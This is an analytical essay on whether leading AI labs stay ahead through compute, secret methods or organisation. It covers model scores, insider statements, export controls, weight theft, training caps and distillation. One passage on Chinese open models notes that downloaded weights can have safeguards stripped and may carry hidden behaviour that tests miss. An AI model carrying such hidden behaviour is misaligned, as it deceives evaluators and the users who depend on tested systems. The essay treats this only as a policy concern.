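| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | – |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |

When Artificial Analysis launched its new index, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came sixth, leaving no Grok or Muse model in the top six. Muse Wonder Full must therefore have trailed Opus 5.5 by at least eight points, up from two on the old index, although it came first on one of the nine tests. GPT-6 Astra narrowed its gap with Opus 5.5 from five points to one. Meta may have tuned its models to well-known tests, as other followers seem to have done. Or the new tests may reward longer and harder work, at which Anthropic and OpenAI are better.

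Meta is also closer to the frontier in time than the 21-point gap between Muse Wonder and Fable 5.2 suggests. The gap grew by seven points after 27 October, when the best score was still 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores two points more than Muse Wonder, matches a level that Anthropic first reached on 1 September, according to Raschka. If the two indexes rank the models in the same order, Muse Wonder was at least six weeks behind when Meta released it on 12 October, and possibly several months.

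Meta does best with small, cheap models, where scale should matter least. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 costs almost three times as much per task as Muse Ember for the same score. By contrast, Muse Wonder costs more than five times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores eleven points higher. If Meta had plenty of chips but poor methods, one would expect its largest models to be close to the top and its small ones to be uncompetitive. However, prices are an imperfect guide because Meta can afford to sell a model cheaply to attract customers.

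### Other companies with money or talent

Microsoft is the closest real example of a rival that has the leader's documents as well as its own chips. An agreement from October 2025 gave it rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 at the latest. It had hired most of the start-up Inflection's staff in 2024. Microsoft trained its first large in-house language model, MAI-1-preview, on about 15,000 H100s, and the model entered a ranking based on users' votes in 13th place in August 2025. The company has since released MAI-Thinking-1, but no Microsoft model was in the top six in October 2026.

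Microsoft's experience is weak evidence that documents and chips are worth little without the people who wrote the documents. Until the 2025 agreement, its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing human-level AI on its own, so it has had only about a year to try. It could also sell OpenAI's models to its customers, which gave it less reason to build a rival. And although it had a legal right to OpenAI's methods, OpenAI's engineers may not have explained how to use them.

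Amazon has plenty of chips of its own design and has invested at least $8 billion in Anthropic, which trains models in Amazon's data centres. Amazon's own model, Ergo, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses about 55 billion of them for each token. Raschka put it about six months behind the best closed models at its release. Like SpaceX, Amazon supplies chips to a lab with better models than its own, so owning data centres was not enough to take the lead.

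Comparing xAI with the French developer Mistral AI gives more support to compute as the explanation. Mistral started in April 2023, a month after xAI, and both began with experienced researchers; Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Mistral had raised less than €3 billion by the end of 2025, while Bloomberg reported that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month in mid-2025. Mistral Large 4 scored 38 in October 2026, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), which put it 20 points behind Opus 5.5. Grok 4.6 had come within two points of the leader in August. The two companies differ in much besides money, but they are about as well matched as any pair in the industry.

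Reflection AI, an American start-up with founders from Google DeepMind, raised $2 billion in October 2025 and announced its first model, Beam, a year later. Lambert considers Beam relevant but less capable than Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model that Meta released the same week. Muse Spark Open was itself behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which had come out in July and August. With $2 billion, good researchers and a year of work, Reflection became a competitor but was still some way behind Chinese companies that had been building models for longer.

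Two other start-ups led by former OpenAI researchers are weaker tests. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in July 2025, but its first product helped customers fine-tune other developers' open-weight models. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion by 2025. It planned to sell nothing before it had built a superintelligence, so until it releases a model, we can't compare its work with other labs' or tell whether its researchers' ideas are any good.

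Companies with much less money have sometimes done as well as Meta. DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics within months, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro now outscores Meta's Muse Wonder. Moonshot may have learned from Claude's outputs, as Anthropic alleges, but Muse Wonder is still behind even though Meta has far more money.

Anthropic was once a latecomer too. Former OpenAI staff, including Amodei, founded it in 2021. In 2023 it spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure, while Meta's capital spending was $28 billion. Claude 3 Opus reached first place in the users' ranking in March 2024, and Anthropic's spending on compute rose enormously afterwards. Anthropic had the know-how before it had most of the money, which followed because investors and customers pay for good models. This complicates any claim that the richest labs lead because they are rich, since some of them became rich because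 they had good methods.

### Three ways to read the record

xAI provides the strongest support for the view that compute is enough. It went from nothing to first place in 28 months and left Mistral, which had similar beginnings and much less money, far behind. On this view, the latecomers still trail because their chips arrived late or were used for other purposes, and no advantage other than compute protects a leader for long. Musk's plan for a model of 6 or 10 trillion parameters is a bet on something like this. Behemoth is the hardest case to explain this way, because Meta was not short of chips in early 2025. SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic is also hard to square with this view, since it gives a competitor the compute that is supposed to decide the race.

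Others will see Meta as proof that methods matter but can be bought, though Meta also changed its managers, software, data and hardware between Llama 4 and the Muse models, and outsiders can't tell which change helped most. On this view, Llama 4 failed because Meta had chips without the right methods, and the Muse models succeeded because it had hired people who knew them. The improvement came within a year, so the knowledge can't have been very hard to transfer. If so, secrecy mainly raises the price of researchers. Of the tenfold gain Meta claims, perhaps 3x was catching up, which is useful but no more than a few months' progress.

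A third possibility is that the hard part is organisation, meaning getting people, software and chips to work together without long interruptions. xAI spent months rewriting its software, Meta rebuilt nearly everything, and Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's methods but did not produce an equal model. This explanation fits many of the facts, but almost too easily, because any company that falls behind can be called badly organised afterwards. It would be more convincing if someone could identify the well-organised companies before seeing their scores.

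These cases rule out the simplest versions of both main claims. Money has not reliably bought the lead, since xAI is the only one of these rich entrants to have reached first place on the index, and it stayed there for about four weeks. Secret methods have not kept the best-funded entrants far behind for long, either. Meta was within months of the frontier less than 18 months after a failed model, and xAI narrowed its gap from about 25 points to two. Both companies had by then hired people from the leading labs, so neither case shows what chips could achieve without such hires.

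Grok 5 should be a better test than most of the earlier models, because Musk has staked so much on its size. If it clearly overtakes Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models with more training compute and no notable new methods, the case for scale will be much stronger. If it has more compute and still trails them, methods or engineering must account for the difference. Outsiders could tell which happened only if all three companies disclosed their training compute.

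## What lab insiders say and what they stand to gain

People inside the labs know how much compute each training run used and which methods their company keeps secret, so they could disclose much of what outsiders have to estimate. But they also own shares, raise money and lobby governments. Dario Amodei is an especially useful source because he has made a well-known statement in support of each side.

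In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and he wanted the US government to help protect them (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still believed his "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which he dates to 2017. It holds that clever techniques don't matter very much and that only about seven things do. Amodei only named these factors, but examples from several labs suggest which of them could involve a short secret.

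| Factor | Could it depend on a few lines of code? |
|---|---|
| The amount of raw compute | No |
| The quantity of data | No |
| The quality and breadth of the data | Sometimes, as with a rule for selecting text |
| How long training lasts | No |
| A goal that training can keep pursuing at any scale | Yes, as with rewards for checkable answers |
| Normalisation, which keeps signals in the network at a stable size | Yes |
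| Conditioning, which keeps training from being far more sensitive to some changes than to others | Yes |

The two statements are partly compatible. When DeepSeek trained with 8-bit numbers, it avoided serious errors by moving a running total to a more precise part of the chip. A fix like this may take little code, but without it a lab could waste a lot of compute. Amodei's hypothesis allows for such fixes because they let a lab use its compute effectively.

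A secret worth $100 million can also be a small improvement. A 2 percent gain in efficiency is worth that much each year to a lab that spends $5 billion a year on compute for research and training. At the growth rates used earlier, such a gain puts the lab less than three days ahead. The lab would need 35 such secrets to double its efficiency, even if their benefits combined fully. Amodei didn't explain the figure. He may have had larger gains in mind, or he may have meant what it cost to find the secrets.

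Other numbers he gave in the same talk imply a larger role for compute. He said that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, while spending rises about tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, spending then accounts for 62 percent of progress and better methods for 38 percent. When asked what could stop progress, he named three things, and only one, the possibility that reasoning models needed further insights, concerned methods. The others were an interruption in the supply of chips and a stock-market fall that cut off funding.

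But if cleverness matters so little, a rival with enough compute should soon find the missing lines of code for itself, and stealing them would save it only a short delay. Amodei told Patel that he expects three or perhaps four companies to share the market, much as in cloud computing, because entering it takes so much capital and expertise. Stealing a few lines of code would provide neither. Patel objected that few technologies spread as fast as AI methods. Amodei answered that some aspects of AI research are not moving so fast, but he did not say which.

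### Weighing an interested statement

Both of Amodei's claims help Anthropic. Valuable secrets give the government a reason to protect the company and investors a reason to value it highly. The importance of compute is a reason to raise billions of dollars and to restrict chip exports to China, a policy Amodei called essential in the same talk.

This doesn't make either claim false. It means that he might have made them even if they were false, so hearing them should change a listener's mind less. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

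odds after = odds before × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

A statement that goes against the speaker's interest is usually stronger evidence than one that serves it. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a lab does or does not have valuable secrets. A chief executive who is raising money might claim to have them 90 percent of the time if they exist and 80 percent of the time if they don't. Because the claim is almost as likely either way, it raises the listener's estimate only from 50 to 53 percent. Now suppose that, instead, an employee with shares in the company says it has no valuable secrets. Employees might admit this 20 percent of the time if it is true and say it 4 percent of the time if it is false. The statement is five times as likely if it is true, so the listener should be 83 percent confident that the employee is right. These percentages are invented,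 but American courts reason in a similar way. They sometimes admit second-hand evidence of a statement against the speaker's own interest, because people rarely make such statements unless they believe them.

Amodei has made a few statements of this kind. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the innovations behind reasoning models came first from OpenAI, his main competitor. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, he told ChinaTalk that a lead of more than two years over China wasn't feasible. He also somewhat weakened his own case for guarding the labs by saying that a thief could run a stolen model fairly easily but would find it substantially harder to use it to develop the next one, because the lab had optimised it for a different cluster.

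Amodei says he formed his hypothesis four years before he co-founded Anthropic, so he can't have invented it to raise money for the company.

A sincere speaker can still be wrong or poorly informed. Amodei told Patel that running a company of 2,500 people makes it hard for him to have concrete research insights, so he probably knows more about Anthropic's budget than about which lines of code matter most.

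### Insiders who doubt that secrets last

The most famous denial that AI labs have a moat, or lasting advantage over competitors, is a Google engineer's memo that SemiAnalysis published in May 2023 as *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked two months earlier, and hobbyists had quickly found cheap ways to fine-tune it. The engineer wrote that they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He also thought Google couldn't keep its methods secret because its researchers regularly left for other companies.

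If he was right, neither secrets nor scale protected Google. His point about secrets has held up fairly well, since many methods did spread within months, but his point about scale has not. Within weeks, researchers at Berkeley showed that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style much better than its factual accuracy. More than three years later, closed labs with enormous budgets still have the best models.

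The engineer wrote the memo to persuade his colleagues to work more closely with open-source developers. Exaggerating the threat would have helped him, so the memo may not be a statement against interest, even though it was bad news for Google's shareholders. He apparently didn't write it for the public, which makes it more believable than a press release. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind at the time, said he disagreed with the memo's conclusions.

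DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that a closed model gives its developer only a temporary moat. He said DeepSeek's moat was its team, which had built up know-how and a culture of innovation. This is close to the idea of tacit know-how. Liang had an interest in saying so, because he was competing for researchers who like to publish and work in a respected team. But he also acted on this view by giving away methods that DeepSeek could have kept secret.

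In the same interview, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. That claim deserves more weight because it gave American supporters of export controls a good argument for keeping them. But he may also have been complaining to win sympathy and help from the Chinese government.

Leopold Aschenbrenner took the opposite view of secrets a month earlier, when he estimated that stealing American methods would be worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power. He had recently lost his job at OpenAI. The company said he had leaked information, while he said a memo he wrote about its poor security was part of the reason. His warnings about security would look much more justified if the labs had such valuable secrets. But he had also worked at OpenAI, so he knew more about the methods than most outsiders did.

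Aschenbrenner then founded an investment firm. The shares it reported owning in 2025 were largely in companies that supply chips, power and data centres. He evidently expected demand for compute to grow, as he had predicted in his essays. This does not show that he had changed his mind about secrets, because investors can't buy shares in a training method. The firm's filings also leave out stakes in private companies, and most of the leading labs were private.

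### Two explanations from Google

Google DeepMind gave two rather different accounts of its progress in the autumn of 2026, after a difficult summer. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, was leaving, and that John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, was going to Anthropic. In July, half a dozen current and former employees told Axios that poor morale was contributing to delays (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026).

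Google then recovered. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the new model 53 points in September, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that class. Argon used 62,000 output tokens per task to reach that score, compared with 27,000 for Astra.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. According to an October article in Decrypt, Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and to investment in its organisation. In August, before Argon came out, an anonymous engineer told Fortune (2026) that when something at Google is failing, the company usually responds with a huge reorganisation and a reallocation of compute. This matches Google's account and makes it more credible, because the engineer had no obvious reason to help Google explain a success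 that had not yet happened.

DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, discussed the lab's progress in an interview with the Financial Times on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article gives no figure for how much self-improvement contributed. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) reports that he also said designing its own chips, building its own data centres and putting its models into its own products helped Google stay competitive.

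Each account suited its audience. Regulators and safety researchers read the October report, and faster self-improvement is a danger that worries them. Many Financial Times readers invest, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A reposted news article, *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, quotes Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, calling self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" for such spending.

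Both accounts could be true. AI may speed up many steps of the work without speeding up the whole, especially if people still have to guide 88 percent of code changes, as Google reports. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and AI may have helped more with some of these than with Argon. Neither account mentions an undisclosed training method, though Google would be unlikely to publicize one.

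Anthropic reports a much larger effect. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published in the week of the company's share-sale filing, quotes it as saying that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than extra compute. A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in such a filing, so this claim deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. But lawyers also fill these documents with warnings to protect the company, and investors may find this one attractive.

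### What the labs refuse to publish

Secrecy can reveal something about what a lab believes because it has drawbacks: researchers like to publish, and outsiders are less inclined to trust a company that hides its work. OpenAI accepted these drawbacks in March 2023, when it released GPT-4 without stating its size, training compute, data or methods, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that nearly all of OpenAI had worked on GPT-4 for a very long time. If it took that much joint effort, a rival would have needed more than a few lines of stolen code to reproduce it.

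Google DeepMind published freely for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun to hold back generative AI papers it considered strategically important for six months. With methods improving threefold a year, the best public ones become about 1.7 times as efficient in that time. DeepMind seems to have thought that a method would lose much of its competitive value within six months, which supports the view that secrets are valuable but short-lived.

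A researcher told the same newspaper that DeepMind had blocked work that would have made Gemini look worse than its rivals. A lab may also say little about its training data because it fears copyright suits. So a lab that withholds details is not necessarily hiding a good method.

Anthropic publishes some kinds of work and withholds others. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had published all its research on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), which had no commercial value for about the first four years. He told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. If Anthropic thought its methods for making models more capable were equally harmless to share, it would presumably publish more of them.

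In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate as saying that progress was about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

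METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. By METR's account, the company wanted to keep out confidential information that might help rival developers move faster. The redactions risked making Anthropic look secretive when it was preparing to sell shares, and the assessment was supposed to help outsiders trust the company. Anthropic therefore probably believed that rivals could learn something useful from a written description, which is what makes a method secret in the sense used here.

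But the redacted material may have been about compute budgets or research plans instead of methods. Anthropic also had little reason to leave in material it was unsure about, because removing too much would harm it less than revealing something valuable. METR says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so even a rival who saw it might not have known what to conclude.

### Non-competes and lawsuits

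In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had non-compete clauses for some staff in Britain, which barred them from joining a rival for up to a year after leaving. DeepMind continued to pay them during that time. A company is unlikely to pay a researcher to stay idle unless it thinks a rival could gain from hiring that person. A year is also long enough for much of what the researcher knows to go out of date. But the clauses also discourage people from leaving at all, and a company might want that even if it had no secrets.

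OpenAI and Anthropic can't do the same with their staff in California, where state law makes nearly all non-competes void. Google still fell behind them in the summer of 2026, even though DeepMind uses these clauses in Britain. This is only weak evidence that the clauses do little to protect a lead, because Google also has many researchers in California.

Companies in California can still sue over stolen trade secrets. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets. It accused two engineers of taking source code. It also complained about a finance executive who knew how xAI built data centres so quickly. The complaint called this part of xAI's "secret sauce", which suggests that xAI considered its ability to add compute quickly a secret too.

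In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file an amended one. She found that xAI had described misconduct by its former employees but had not adequately alleged any by OpenAI. To win, xAI would have to show that OpenAI had acquired or used the secrets unlawfully, not just that it had hired people who knew them. She did not address whether the secrets were valuable.

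xAI's willingness to sue suggests that it thought they were. However, Elon Musk was already in a bitter legal dispute with OpenAI, and a lawsuit can also frighten other employees into staying. The small number of such suits between leading labs is just as hard to interpret. Perhaps little of value leaves with employees, or perhaps the labs can't prove what a former colleague remembers. A lab that sues must also describe its secrets to the court and may have to hand over documents to a competitor's lawyers. Labs that regularly hire from one another have a further reason to hold back, since each could be the next defendant.

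### Spending on chips and on people

Labs spend heavily on both compute and researchers. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a licensing deal with the start-up Character.AI, largely to bring back Shazeer, who left again less than two years later. The deal equaled about 5 percent of Alphabet's capital spending that year. Alphabet plans to raise capital spending to $205 billion in 2026, nearly four times the 2024 total, and Google will still own those chips and buildings if its researchers leave.

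Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing four large models, among them GPT-4. Chips and other hardware made up most of the rest. Spending on compute has grown enormously since then, so pay is probably a smaller fraction of the cost now.

These percentages don't measure how much each kind of spending contributed to a lab's lead. A lab that manages its money well spends on chips and people until another dollar on either would bring roughly the same gain. Its budget therefore reflects what it expects from further spending, not what it has gained from methods it already knows, which cost little to keep using however valuable they are. High pay is ambiguous too, because a new employee may bring a rival's secrets, general skill or both.

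Amodei gave Patel an example in which more training compute is a poor use of money. Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. Raising the share for training to 70 percent would cost $20 billion and give it 1.4 times as much training compute. At the growth rates used earlier, this would put the company about a month and a half ahead. He thought the money might be better spent on serving more customers or hiring better engineers. He made up the numbers, and the argument also helps him explain to investors why Anthropic doesn't buy even more chips. But Amodei believes that compute matters more than cleverness, and his example implies that even a very rich lab can reach a point where it gains more by spending on people than on compute.

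Google sells computing power to Anthropic, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, has made a similar choice. A company that cared most about having the best model, and thought compute would decide who had it, would probably keep its chips. According to SemiAnalysis, Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, said that selling to a competitor of Gemini was a natural consequence of being a "platform company". Google may care more about its cloud revenue, or Kurian's division may have won an internal argument with DeepMind. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it can profit from the chips even if they help Claude beat Gemini.

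## What each answer would mean for AI governance

Governments have to choose policies without the figures that would settle the dispute. Restricting access to chips makes most sense if closed labs lead because of scale, while protecting the labs' files makes most sense if they lead because of secret methods. If they lead because of methods that need scale, restricting chips also reduces what a rival can gain from stolen files.

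### Chip export controls

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. After DeepSeek came close to American models with few chips, many commentators concluded that the ban had failed. Amodei argued in January 2025 that efficiency gains made it more important:

1. Labs spend efficiency gains on stronger models, so cheaper training doesn't reduce the number of chips they want.
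2. AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost everything will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Several American companies will have those chips.
3. China can get that many only if the controls fail. Smugglers can hide $1 billion worth of chips, but hardly $100 billion.

The first step is well supported, but it doesn't show that controls matter more than before. By the earlier formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 10.2 months behind, whether or not both adopt a new 2x method. Shared efficiency gains are therefore no reason to lift the controls, and they are a reason to tighten them only if the new methods work better at larger scale. Amodei's better reason for thinking controls matter more is that DeepSeek's engineers proved very talented. If China doesn't lack skill, chips may be its main constraint.

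Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues, by contrast, that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing engineers to do more with less computing power, while costing American companies sales. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also opposed giving up the Chinese market.

For this effect to outweigh the controls, the extra inventions would have to be worth more than the missing chips. Suppose the controls raise the American advantage in compute from 3x to 10x. That adds about five months to the lag, and to cancel it Chinese labs would need new methods worth 3.3x as much compute. They would also have to keep those methods private, but DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of theirs. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that DeepSeek's efficiency may come partly from a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips from before the controls.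 Allen seems right to see some merit in the claim that the controls failed to restrain China, and to reject the idea that strong AI doesn't need huge numbers of advanced chips.

The controls have had large gaps. Huang and President Trump arranged for Nvidia to sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip, by way of the United States, which collected a 25 percent tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). In July an American official told Congress that very few had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in one quarter before it stopped shipping them (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, more than DeepSeek's estimated fleet in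 early 2025.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That many H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation would perform 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro.

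Data centres networked to work as one share a single threshold, which makes a large training run hard to hide. Experiments are easier to hide, because a company could rent 760 chips from each of several unconnected sites. The rule will therefore probably do more to limit the size of Chinese models than to stop Chinese labs from finding new methods.

It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though some American companies are exempt. Members of Congress want to go further, and the House has passed a bill on remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Senate proposals would let Congress review chip licences, have the government track chips, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

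### Protecting methods from theft

Weights are much easier to guard than ideas because they are so large. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 2 terabytes. If the lab limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold it to 1 megabit per second, a thief would need about 185 days to copy it. Ten pages of text describing an idea would take a quarter of a second, and an employee could remember the main points without copying anything.

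In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and defined five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They judged that labs could not yet reach it and would need help from national security agencies to do so. Even that level would not stop a researcher from describing a method to a friend at a rival lab.

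The best-documented theft concerns hardware and engineering. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. In another case, The New York Times reported that a hacker entered an OpenAI staff forum in early 2023 and took details of the company's designs, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

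OpenAI's security still had serious weaknesses in July 2026, when the start-up Hacktron took over two employees' accounts. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a state could do the same, and that stealing a superhuman AI researcher would erase the American lead. On this view, labs shouldn't push the frontier until they can keep out state hackers. The break-in is good evidence that outsiders could reach OpenAI's internal systems, but weaker evidence that they could have stolen the model weights.

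None of these cases shows a rival training a better model with what it took. But public cases are a poor sample, because a skilled spy may leave no trace and phone calls go unrecorded. At the growth rates used earlier, stolen methods worth 2x would bring a thief about three months closer to the leader, and methods worth 10x about ten months. Stolen weights are valuable whichever explanation of the lead is right, because they contain the combined results of the victim's methods, data and compute.

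Secrecy also makes a lab harder to check, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could read confidential plans without publishing them. Any of them might leak, but a few more people add little to the risk at a company with thousands of employees.

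### Caps on training runs

Some proposals would limit the compute in any single training run. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, recommends a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. As Forethought points out, the draft also estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. After t years, a run at the cap would therefore be as good as one that takes

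10²⁴ × 3ᵗ

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, then after three years a training run at the draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods. To hold ability constant, the countries would have to lower the cap to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP over the same period. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods, though it concedes that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

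Forethought argues that the threefold rate is too high for a world with a cap, because much of the past gain came from using a few methods at ever larger scale. In the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 7 months as compute grew, but only about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Patel and Han's small experiments, in which data also improved, suggest a gain of 1.57x a year. The table shows how long it would be, at each of the three rates, before a run at the cap could match V4-Pro, which took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain.

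| Rate of improvement under the cap | Value of a capped run after three years, in today's FLOP | Time until a capped run matches V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| Needed compute halves every 13 months | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 years |
| 1.57x a year | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 years |

Scale-dependence could therefore more than double the life of a cap. The two slower rates come from experiments no larger than a hundred-thousandth of the proposed cap, so they are rough guides. The cap could also erode faster if developers train small models on the outputs of existing large ones, or if AI agents speed up the search for methods. A cap on single runs also doesn't limit the number of runs. Experiments at the maximum size would cost about $2.2 million each, so a rich lab could afford thousands of them.

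A compute cap would also make secret methods more important. If every lab is allowed the same amount of compute, the lab with the best secret methods has the best model, and its rivals have more reason to steal those methods.

*AI 2040*, another proposal, would raise the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing the search for better methods. Forethought doubts that this would work, because more compute makes good methods easier to notice. A lab might dismiss a new design's 1.2x advantage at 10²⁶ FLOP as measurement error. Forethought puts the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 6x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28x at 10¹⁷. If the new design's advantage grew at that rate, it would reach about 120x at 10³². At the slower rate found for mixture of experts, it would reach about 3x to 5x, which is still hard to miss. Forethought adds that if nobody had discovered the transformer,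 even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM on today's clusters.

This is a good objection to holding back methods during a million-fold increase in compute. It depends on future methods behaving like the transformer, and the evidence for that is weakest in reinforcement learning, where much of the recent progress has been.

### Chinese open models and distillation

A US Senate bill of January 2025 would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, and a bipartisan bill that June would have barred federal agencies from using Chinese models. The distillation accusations of 2026 gave supporters of such restrictions a new argument. If Moonshot or DeepSeek trains on Claude's answers and then gives its model away, Anthropic, which paid to develop Claude, loses sales that help fund its next computing cluster. Supporters also worry about security, since anyone can strip the safeguards from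 downloaded weights, and a model could contain hidden behaviour that tests miss.

Opponents can answer that banning Americans from downloading Chinese models would do little to slow Chinese labs, and that nobody can recall the copies people already have. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers doesn't need to send data to China. American researchers would also lose useful tools. Anthropic tested its research agents' ideas on Alibaba's Qwen models, and CAISI could test DeepSeek's and Zhipu AI's models on its own machines because the weights were public. The security worries justify keeping untested models out of sensitive government systems, but most of the harm from a general ban would fall on Americans.

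Stopping distillation at the source is more promising, because it would slow the follower. If training on a leader's outputs cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of 2.6, preventing it entirely would add about four months to the follower's lag. Labs can check customers' identities, close suspicious accounts and hide their models' reasoning, though this places some burden on honest customers. Companies that buy transcripts from data vendors would still get around these measures.

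### Pacing and the size of the lead

How far a leader can slow down without losing its place depends on how close its rivals are. Suppose the leader slows to a fraction v of its usual pace while a follower L months behind continues as before. The follower gains 1 − v months on the leader every month, so it draws level after

L / (1 − v) months

If the lag is six months and the leader halves its pace, the follower catches up after a year, and the frontier is then six months behind where it would have been. If the leader stops completely, the delay is the same, but the follower catches up in six months. At any reduced pace, the leader can delay the frontier by the length of its lead before the follower catches up.

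Amodei wrote in September that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if it gave safety work even "an extra year or two". Estimates of the open-weight lag range from about three to eight months, so the American lead alone can't provide that much time if Chinese labs keep their pace.

A follower might also slow down when the leader does. If a share c of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, that part slows too, and the leader can delay for L / (1 − c) before losing its lead, where L is the follower's current lag. With a six-month lag and half of the progress copied, that would be a year. The source of the lead also matters. A leader with more chips can slow its research, continue building data centres and speed up again if a rival gets close. Secret methods are less reliable for regaining speed, because they can leak or become outdated while the leader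 waits.

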